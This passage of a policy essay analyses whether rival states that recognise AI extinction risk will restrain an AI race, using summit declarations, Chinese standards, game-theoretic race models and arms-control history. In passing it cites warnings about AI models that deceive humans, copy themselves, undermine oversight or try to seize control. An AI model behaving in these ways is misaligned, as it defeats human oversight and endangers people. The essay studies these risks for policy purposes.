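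Governments could now all see, in one document, that some serious scientists expected disaster and others thought the idea implausible. This made the disagreement common knowledge, and a minister could cite it to argue either for caution or for carrying on as before. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a year later models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight, but experts still disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

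The International AI Safety Report also warned that competition between countries can lead them to accept larger risks to stay ahead. Governments that sent delegates to Paris had sponsored the report, which was published before the summit.

### Whether the signatures meant anything

In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Matt Sheehan (2024), who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted that the Bletchley Declaration put no new requirements on anyone and that China had reasons to take part besides concern about AI risk. Its officials had repeatedly worried that others would cut China out of international rule-making, and signing kept it involved. Every other signatory's motives are open to the same doubt, since a government that regards extinction as science fiction loses nothing by agreeing that AI might cause serious harm.

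A government that intends to race gains if its rival slows down, so it has a reason to profess fear even if it feels none. If governments would sign whether or not they were afraid, their signatures are weak evidence of fear.

China's record on military AI gives the doubt some support. In 2023 it was among about 60 nations that endorsed a call to action on responsible military use of AI at a meeting in The Hague. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* describes that call as modest and without legal commitment. China declined to endorse the more detailed blueprint produced by the second meeting, in Seoul in 2024. The Dutch defence minister said the previous year had been more about "creating shared understanding" and that governments were now moving towards action. On civilian AI, too, China accepted the general text at Bletchley but not the more specific one in Seoul. These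 are only two cases, and Beijing may have had separate reasons for each refusal. Still, this is roughly what one would expect from a government that is willing to endorse a shared understanding as long as it doesn't have to act on it.

Statements that are easy to make still create shared knowledge. Before November 2023, an American official might have wondered whether a Chinese counterpart had ever considered that AI could escape human control, or would laugh at the suggestion. Afterwards, each knew that the other's government had accepted the same paragraph on the subject, and each knew that the other knew. Either could raise the risk without first showing that it was a serious concern, even if the signatures were insincere.

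The reply is right, but it doesn't fully support the recognition claim. The declaration made it common knowledge that both governments professed concern about catastrophic harm and problems of control, but it could not do the same for extinction, which it doesn't mention. Professing concern also doesn't prove that a government believes in the risk, so a rival will look for other evidence. Some of the better evidence is what a government tells its own companies, since it has less reason to posture for them and pays part of the cost of any rule.

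### What each capital had accepted

China's own policy statements contained more evidence of concern about AI risk than outsiders often assume. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative with a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for oversight systems for AI safety in a major policy document issued about once every five years. Sheehan observes that they placed the item near food safety and biosecurity, among threats to the public, and covered AI-generated content in a separate section. He is careful about the translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and an official explainer on the document focused on jobs and privacy.

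In 2024 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, told providers of generative AI to watch for models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). That September it released a safety framework that lists the risk of AI becoming autonomous and attempting to seize control from humans, as described in China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024). No text that China had signed with other governments stated this risk so directly.

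The TC260 rules for providers closely resemble what the ministers in Seoul wrote about deception and self-replication. The two leading AI powers had thus identified much the same dangerous abilities in the same year, in separate documents, and each could read the other's. But the Chinese rules also require providers to suspend a user who makes three requests in a row for "illegal" or "unhealthy" content, and they devote much attention to threats to the socialist system. An American reader could easily take them for censorship rules that include a paragraph on runaway AI.

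In China, the warnings about extinction came from scientists, some of whom had influence with the government. Yi Zeng, China's nominee to Bengio's panel, signed the 2023 statement and told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of "causing the extinction of humankind", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, and Lan Xue, who chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the science ministry, co-authored a 2023 paper that warned of the same outcome. Sheehan argues that such academics have more influence on policy than their American counterparts. China's leaders had therefore probably heard the argument from people they trusted. It is not known whether they believed it,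 and they were at least as worried about falling behind the United States. Chinese policy advisers often quote an old party phrase that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

The Biden administration had joined the Bletchley Declaration and all three Seoul texts. Representative Don Beyer went further, telling a journalist that Congress must not ignore "the end of humanity", even at odds of one in a thousand. Senators were more cautious. One bipartisan group asked committees to work out how likely artificial general intelligence was and how large its risks would be, and another focused on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. These statements come from the collection by Wasil and Durgin, who looked for people acknowledging extreme risks and did not try to measure how common the view was. None of their American examples comes from a president.

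The US acknowledgements had also come largely from the Biden administration, which left office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. Donald Trump's vice president, JD Vance, set out the new government's approach in Paris. The declarations did not bind the new officials to their predecessors' view. Chinese diplomats had to start finding out again what American officials feared, whatever they had learned from Bletchley and Seoul.

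European leaders had come closest to speaking of extinction in public. Of the two who had read out the extinction sentence, only von der Leyen was still in office. She led an institution with real power over the European market, but Europe had few frontier AI companies. Sunak had lost the general election in July 2024, and the Labour government that replaced him had supported the safety report without repeating his warning. France, the host, had signed at both earlier summits, and its minister had talked mostly about opportunity when welcoming Bengio's report.

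On this evidence, the first premise did not hold in February 2025. The United States and China had jointly accepted that AI could do catastrophic harm and might be hard to control, and each knew that the other had accepted this, at least until the American election. Neither government had publicly accepted that AI could kill everyone, and no sign of a private understanding between them has emerged. Six months earlier, Sheehan wrote that even narrow technical cooperation required mutual recognition of a common threat. He thought the two countries were closer to that recognition than they had been a year before, but still expected the pressure to build AI first to make binding agreements unlikely.

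The Paris summit therefore cannot refute the strongest version of the recognition claim, but it can still test the modest one, because partial recognition ought to produce some cooperation. The ministers in Seoul had set a goal that can serve as a measure. They aimed to develop proposals, in time for the summit in France, on the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe and on the capabilities that could make them severe. Meeting this goal fell far short of limiting what anyone could build. The 27 signatory countries, including the United States and Britain, only had to follow up on a danger they had already described in detail.

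## Whether knowing the danger makes restraint the better choice

The second premise of the recognition claim is that most leaders who accepted that AI could kill everyone would rather both sides held back than both raced. This is presumably true. Even so, racing can be each side's best choice, because a leader decides for only one country and has to guess what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show how large the danger must be before restraint becomes the better choice.

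### A race between two states

Suppose two rival states can each either race to build the most powerful AI or hold back. Both score extinction as 0 and both holding back as 1. If both race and the world survives, neither pulls ahead and each gets 1. If only one races and the world survives, the racer dominates and gets 1.5, while the other gets 0.5. The scores are invented, but the reasoning depends only on how they compare with one another.

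Suppose both governments think the risk of extinction is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do. A lone racer has a 90% chance of getting 1.5, for an average of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The state that held back has a 90% chance of getting 0.5, for an average of 0.45. If both race, each has an 85% chance of getting 1, for an average of 0.85. The table compares these averages with those for two governments that put the risks at 40% and 50%.

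| What happens | Value to the state at risks of 10% and 15% | Value to the state at risks of 40% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Both hold back | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both race | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0.45 | 0.30 |

At risks of 10% and 15%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A state that races gets 1.35 instead of 1 if its rival holds back, and 0.85 instead of 0.45 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.85 each, when they could have got 1 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments accept that AI might kill everyone and prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so the second premise holds, but they still race. Inspections alone would not change their minds, because a state that knew its rival had stopped would still do better by racing.

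At risks of 40% and 50%, holding back is the best response to a rival that holds back, since it yields 1 and racing yields 0.9. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, yielding 0.5 rather than 0.3. This is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Both states holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

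One game changes into the other when the risk is one-third. Racing alone is worth 1.5 times the chance of survival, so it is worth less than 1 when that chance is below two-thirds.

A government whose estimate of the risk has passed one-third still needs confidence that its rival will hold back. If the risk is 40% when one side races and 50% when both do, holding back gains 0.1 if the rival also holds back (1 instead of 0.9) and loses 0.2 if the rival races (0.3 instead of 0.5). Because the possible loss is twice the possible gain, holding back is the better choice only if the government is more than two-thirds confident that the rival will do the same. A government that thinks the rival is equally likely to race or hold back will race, despite believing that a race between the two has a 50% chance of killing everyone.

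The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one puts the risks at 40% and 50% and the other at 10% and 15%, the less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one can see this and races too, because its payoff is 0.5 from racing and 0.3 from restraint. Convincing one government is therefore not enough. A worried government would also race if its rival were just as worried but had kept quiet about it, so the first premise requires each side to know that the other accepts the risk.

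### How bad extinction is, and how good winning is

A leader with different values would switch from racing to restraint at a different level of risk. In the game above, a state loses its full value of 1 in extinction and half of it by losing the race, so extinction is only twice as bad as losing. Someone who counts all the lost future generations, as Ord does, would score extinction far below 0. If extinction is worth −3.5, racing alone stops being the better choice once the risk passes 10%.

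*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar result with slightly different payoffs. A leader who considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer a mutual pause to racing alone once the risk of doom passes 10%. How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect this threshold, because the leader does not lose to the rival in either case.

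A larger prize raises the dividing line. If a lone racer would get 2 instead of 1.5, racing alone is the better choice until the risk reaches one-half, and if it would get 3, until the risk reaches two-thirds. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that governments which take AI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that economic and military dominance is at stake. This could cancel the effect of recognising the danger. Suppose an alarming new model convinces both governments that a lone racer would run a 40% risk instead of 10%, and also that the winner would get 2. Racing alone is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, still more than 1, so the prisoner's dilemma remains even though the estimated risk has quadrupled.

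The second premise can also be false. In the game above, a race that the world survives is worth no more to the two states together than mutual restraint, but a race might bring new medicines and economic growth sooner. If each state got 1.2 from surviving a race between them, a 15% risk would leave the race worth 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, and both would prefer it to holding back. Neither state would then want a treaty, a situation game theorists call a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. Two players who always develop unsafely would collect 68 points each if there were no risk of disaster, while two who always develop safely collect 59 each. The safe pair does better only if the unsafe players' risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%.

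A state that cares only about its own survival may also race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine a United States that is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it stops, China will go ahead, ending in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it builds, because 10% is less than 20%.

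Katzke and Futerman think such a race would be unwise. They argue that governments would have reason to race only if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, but a technology that powerful would also create serious risks of war, loss of control and tyranny at home. They conclude that both states should prefer that nobody build it, which makes the race an assurance game. In their example, the United States would switch from racing to restraint if it believed the chance of China going ahead was below 10%, even if it learned nothing new about extinction risk.

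### When every team knows the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaces the choice between racing and holding back with a sliding scale of safety. Its model is the formal version of the race that Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence*.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

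Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. The teams give up more or less safety depending on what they know about one another's capability, and Armstrong and his colleagues worked out three cases.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity, so the extra chance of winning is worth se × ε/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so more enmity or more teams means less safety. If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution.

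If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A team with capability c chooses safety level s = c/(en − e + 1), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the risk depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. The best team wins only if its precautions do not slow it so much that the runner-up would gain by cutting safety to overtake it. It therefore sets its safety level, s, to Δ/e, where e is enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.3, s is 0.3 and the winner runs a 70% risk of disaster.

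The next table gives the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2. At that value, teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the boost a team gets from dropping every precaution.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
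| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving enmity nearly halves the risk where there is any risk, and adding three more teams greatly raises it. More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Teams that know only their own capability take big risks when they are weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, a strong winner will also take big risks if the runner-up is close behind, and close races are more common than races in which every team is weak.

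The pattern has exceptions. If enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and the weight on capability (μ) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if every team knows all the capabilities and 78% if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger slightly when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be weak.

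In this model, information about who is ahead is harmful, and more knowledge of the danger would not help because the teams already know about it. To reduce the risk, the paper recommends building trust between rivals, sharing technology and merging projects, which lower enmity or the number of teams. It also considers keeping capabilities secret, but notes that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

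### Not knowing where disaster begins

In these calculations, the players know how likely a disaster is. With AI, nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before people lost control of it. Laboratory experiments on climate cooperation suggest that not knowing such a threshold can make people much less likely to cooperate.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student €31. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Each member would end up with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips and €16 if no one bought any. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

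Half of the 40 groups knew that the threshold was 150. For some of these, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, but this uncertainty made no significant difference. Eighteen of the 20 groups avoided the disaster, and the other two each failed because one student broke a pledge. The remaining groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel set it after they had bought their chips. Sixteen of these 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding disaster, and the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it. These 20 groups proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, but bought only about half as many chips.

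If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 100 chips, an extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the student who buys it, and every chip also returns 5 cents, so a selfish student won't spend €1 on it. Each chip does more to prevent disaster when the range is narrower. If the range is R chips wide, an extra chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to the buyer, which reaches €1 only when R is 15.8 or less. The students are in a prisoner's dilemma if the range is wider than that. If it is narrower, they are in a coordination game, in which each will do their share if they expect the others to.

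Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with 500 students:

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups (of ten) certain to avoid disaster | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

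In the 145–155 version, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Widening the range by only ten chips, to 140–160, took it past the dividing line, and every group failed.

Later experiments complicate the result. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game and gave some groups a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range where the threshold could lie. A warning that narrowed the range to within 10% of the threshold's expected value raised contributions, though it did not reliably prevent disaster. One that narrowed it to within 30% did not help. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a larger study by the same researchers, tested 750 people. Uncertainty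 did not significantly reduce contributions when players had to give up about half of their money to reach the threshold, but it did when they had to give up about three-quarters. Uncertainty about the threshold may therefore matter most when avoiding disaster requires a large sacrifice, such as giving up the lead in AI.

If states behave like these students, disagreement over whether a runaway AI would kill everyone or only most people may matter less for cooperation than disagreement over when it could happen. Experts who contributed to the International AI Safety Report disagreed about the timing. A government that thinks the danger lies somewhere in the next ten generations of models has little reason to stop at the next one. This also makes the ministers' plan in Seoul to propose thresholds at which a model's risks become severe more important than it looked. But a threshold chosen by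 diplomats would probably not be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that only a threshold set by science is credible, and advise negotiators to look for other ways to hold states to an agreement, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out.

The comparison with AI is loose. The students were equals who stood to lose €15, and none could gain power over the others by crossing the threshold. They all accepted that a threshold existed, which many politicians and some researchers would dispute for AI. Even so, the students facing an uncertain threshold bought many chips, although pure self-interest predicts they would buy none. Fear produced some cooperation in these games, as the modest version of the recognition claim predicts, but not enough to avoid disaster.

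### Race models since 2025

In several recent models, the race becomes a different kind of game as the danger grows. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one-half, of developing AGI first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and in a coordination game if it is less.

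The left side of this condition is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, that gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. A loss of 3 from catastrophe is then enough to make cooperation stable, even though the prize is 10, because accelerating only improves a country's chance of winning the prize. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a different model and also suggests that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

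In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad losing control would have to be before a pause was in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe in exchange for speed. They measure the harm from losing control against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1.

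If the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two switch points for the harm from losing control. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses even if its rival races. Both switch points are lower when the winner's advantage is smaller.

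If one state has a modest lead (0.1 on their scale), it will join a mutual pause once it rates the harm from losing control at about 0.4, but its rival will join only at about 2.8. The leader gains more from a pause because both sides slow down and it remains the likely winner. This contradicts the common worry that the leading country has the most to lose from a freeze, at least if development resumes later. It also suggests that the country behind may need more convincing about the danger.

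Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the new government institutes for AI safety. The polls and warnings are evidence of what the public and scientists think. The declaration is weaker evidence about governments, because they gave up nothing by signing it. An institute that tests models shows that a government is concerned, but not that it would give up a lead.

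Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time, while the other models treat the race as a single decision or a series of rounds. They suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

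Their results depend on how the risk compares with the growth a firm gives up by slowing to the speed of safety research. If both firms slow down, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If the risk of disaster over time is below this amount, firms race. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. If the risk is above this higher figure, racing at full speed is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while whatever its rival does. Between the two figures, both racing and restraint are stable, as in the assurance game.

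The choice also depends on how far AI is ahead of safety research at the start. If it is already far ahead, the leading firm keeps racing even when the risk is high enough to favor restraint from other starting points, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, and the existing AI would stay dangerous during a pause. Leaders who become convinced of the danger late may therefore find that slowing down is no longer the better choice.

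Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can hide what they have built until they release it, a firm that breaks an agreement can build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate risks, restraint holds only if others find out soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but their teams choose once and cannot react, so they learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can answer a breach by racing, and need information to notice one. Publishing who is ahead could therefore make a race more dangerous while there is no agreement, but help to keep an agreement once it exists.

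*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result, in which a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter the race and only widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", where rational players deploy AI early although they expect to lose by it. The simple game at the start of this section can show how a risk might stop affecting a state's decision. If one racer creates as much danger as two, a state whose rival races has the same chance of survival whatever it does. If the world survives, the state gets 1 by racing and 0.5 by holding back, so it races at any risk short of certain extinction. The risk still matters when the rival would hold back, so how far the pessimistic result applies depends on whether the two states can persuade each other to wait.

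### What the models leave out

The models treat each state as a single person with a list of scores, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president who faces an election every four years may choose what helps in the short term over what is best for the country. Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience makes restraint harder to sustain, so short terms of office would make the problem worse. But domestic politics can also favour restraint. In a poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should not be developed until it is shown to be safe and controllable. A president who wanted their votes would have a reason to slow down that none of the models include. The calculations still work if the scores are those of whoever makes the decision, but those scores are harder to guess.

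Another objection is that faster development may not be less safe. Abraham and colleagues note that hasty development could cause small accidents, and that a country might then lose its lead because of a public backlash. Careful development might then be faster, and the race less dangerous than the models assume. The threat of backlash would help prevent ordinary failures, which customers and voters can see, but it would help less with loss of control, because there may be no small accident beforehand to warn anyone. Faster safety research would not be a complete answer either. In one version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh find that a mutual race can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

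The models also assume that nothing is worse than extinction, and some leaders may disagree. During the Second World War the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, but a head of government might make the opposite choice. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other so much they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but leave them out of the model. Leaders may also have personal motives. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that someone in power might see superintelligence as a chance to escape ageing and death.

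The simple game can include a leader who fears defeat more than extinction. Suppose that losing the race is worth −1 instead of 0.5, while extinction is still worth 0 and its risk is still 40% if one side races and 50% if both do. If the rival holds back, holding back is still the better choice, because it brings 1 and racing alone brings 0.9. But if the rival races, holding back now brings 0.6 × −1 = −0.6, compared with 0.5 for racing. This leader would need to be about 92% sure that the rival would hold back, instead of 67%, before doing the same. Convincing the leader that AI is dangerous could still help, but only if the rival could offer something close to proof that it had stopped.

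## How states came to limit earlier dangers

The third premise of the recognition claim is that states wanting mutual restraint can assure each other they will keep to it. Governments have needed such assurance before, over nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals, and climate change. They achieved it in some cases and failed in others, and awareness of the danger explains only part of the difference.

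### Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan

Physicists warned of a nuclear arms race before anyone had built a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the warning to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August. After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many politicians and officials came to see the bomb as a threat to humanity's existence. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to work out how to control atomic energy.

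The American proposal came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. They recommended a world authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make bombs. They doubted that inspectors could police national programmes, according to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, although the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on inspectors today. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman, to present the plan in June 1946. Baruch called it "the last, best hope of earth", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, and added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto.

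Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban nuclear weapons first and discuss checks afterwards. The Americans wanted checks first and would have given up their own bombs last. Either order would have left one country exposed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have scrapped its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have begun by revealing its uranium and its research, and the United States could then have abandoned the agreement after learning both. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that these secrets were all the Soviets had to bargain with, and that his own government wanted them before deciding whether to go ahead.

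Zaidi and Dafoe identify a deeper obstacle, the trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may endanger the other. The Americans would have needed inspectors all over the Soviet Union to be confident that Stalin had no secret bomb programme, and the inspectors' findings would have revealed targets for American bombers. Shared fear of nuclear war would not have removed this problem.

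On 31 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

The failure of the Baruch Plan may not count against the claim that recognising a danger makes states cooperate, because it is doubtful that the leaders recognised the danger in the same way. Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that he did not appear to fear its effects or an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Many American officials were complacent too. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union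 tested a bomb in 1949.

Neither government clearly preferred mutual restraint, so better inspection alone would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think better-run policymaking would not have saved it either. They list few changes that might have, one of which is policymakers who were "radically more concerned about the nuclear arms race". This gives some support to the claim that shared recognition of a danger makes states cooperate. They also warn that this is only one case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

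### Nuclear weapons: the treaties that followed

The first treaty to limit the nuclear competition came 17 years after Baruch's speech. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, trace it from a Soviet proposal of May 1955, which they regard as propaganda, to the signing in August 1963. By the late 1950s the public in many countries feared radioactive fallout from tests, and President Eisenhower was worried about the arms race. A conference of experts concluded in 1958 that monitoring stations, backed by inspections where needed, could verify a ban on all tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then stopped testing for nearly three years while they negotiated.

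Talks on a nuclear test ban stalled over inspections, which the Soviet government regarded as cover for spying. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, compared American assurances to a cat promising to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. In July 1963 the negotiators excluded underground tests, which were the hardest for outsiders to detect, and agreed within ten days to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin.

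The same solution had been available since September 1961, when President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests that would have needed no inspectors. Moscow refused it. In October 1962 the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Being able to check the agreement was not enough to persuade Moscow in 1961, and the near-disaster probably helped to change minds by 1963. But the Soviet Union had also carried out dozens of tests in the meantime and may have felt less need for more.

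The treaty did little to slow the arms race. To win over the American military chiefs, Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of underground tests, and underground testing continued for three more decades. Kimball and Boese add that ending the visible explosions reduced public pressure for stronger limits.

In 1968 states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in the countries without nuclear weapons. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and nine have it today. Fear of nuclear war helped the treaty, but so did the superpowers' interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, American promises to defend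 allies, and help with civilian nuclear power. Inspection is also manageable because making plutonium or highly enriched uranium requires specialised plants.

The United States and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range weapons in 1972 and later reduced them. Early agreements relied on satellites to count missile silos, and from 1987 each side also let the other's inspectors visit its bases. New START, the last of these treaties, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. It provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and two data exchanges, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty now caps the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, for the first time since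 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared together that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and made the same declaration, as Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The leaders still recognized the danger, but this time they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

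In 1985 and in 2026, rival leaders publicly accepted the same danger, which brought them close to common knowledge of it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union wanted relief from the cost of the arms race, and Gorbachev was willing to admit inspectors. In 2026 Russia was at war in Ukraine, and China refused to discuss limits while its arsenal was much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. Unless the 2026 declaration was insincere, it is strong evidence that shared recognition of a danger is not enough to produce limits.

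### Biological weapons

States had banned the use of germ weapons in war in 1925, but many kept the right to develop them. In November 1969 the United States announced the end of its offensive programme, for the reasons of national advantage that Kissinger later described to Tegmark. Britain proposed a treaty, the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, less than three years after the American announcement. The convention took effect in 1975 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of an entire class of weapons.

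Negotiators reached agreement quickly partly because they left out the hardest question, how to verify compliance. The British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the American and Soviet negotiators deleted both, according to CISSM, a research centre on international security at the University of Maryland. Any state that joined therefore had to rely on the others' assurances that they were complying.

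The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a huge scale. Testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Outsiders learned most from people who had worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy director, followed in 1992, according to CISSM (2019). In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about the programme and banned it by decree.

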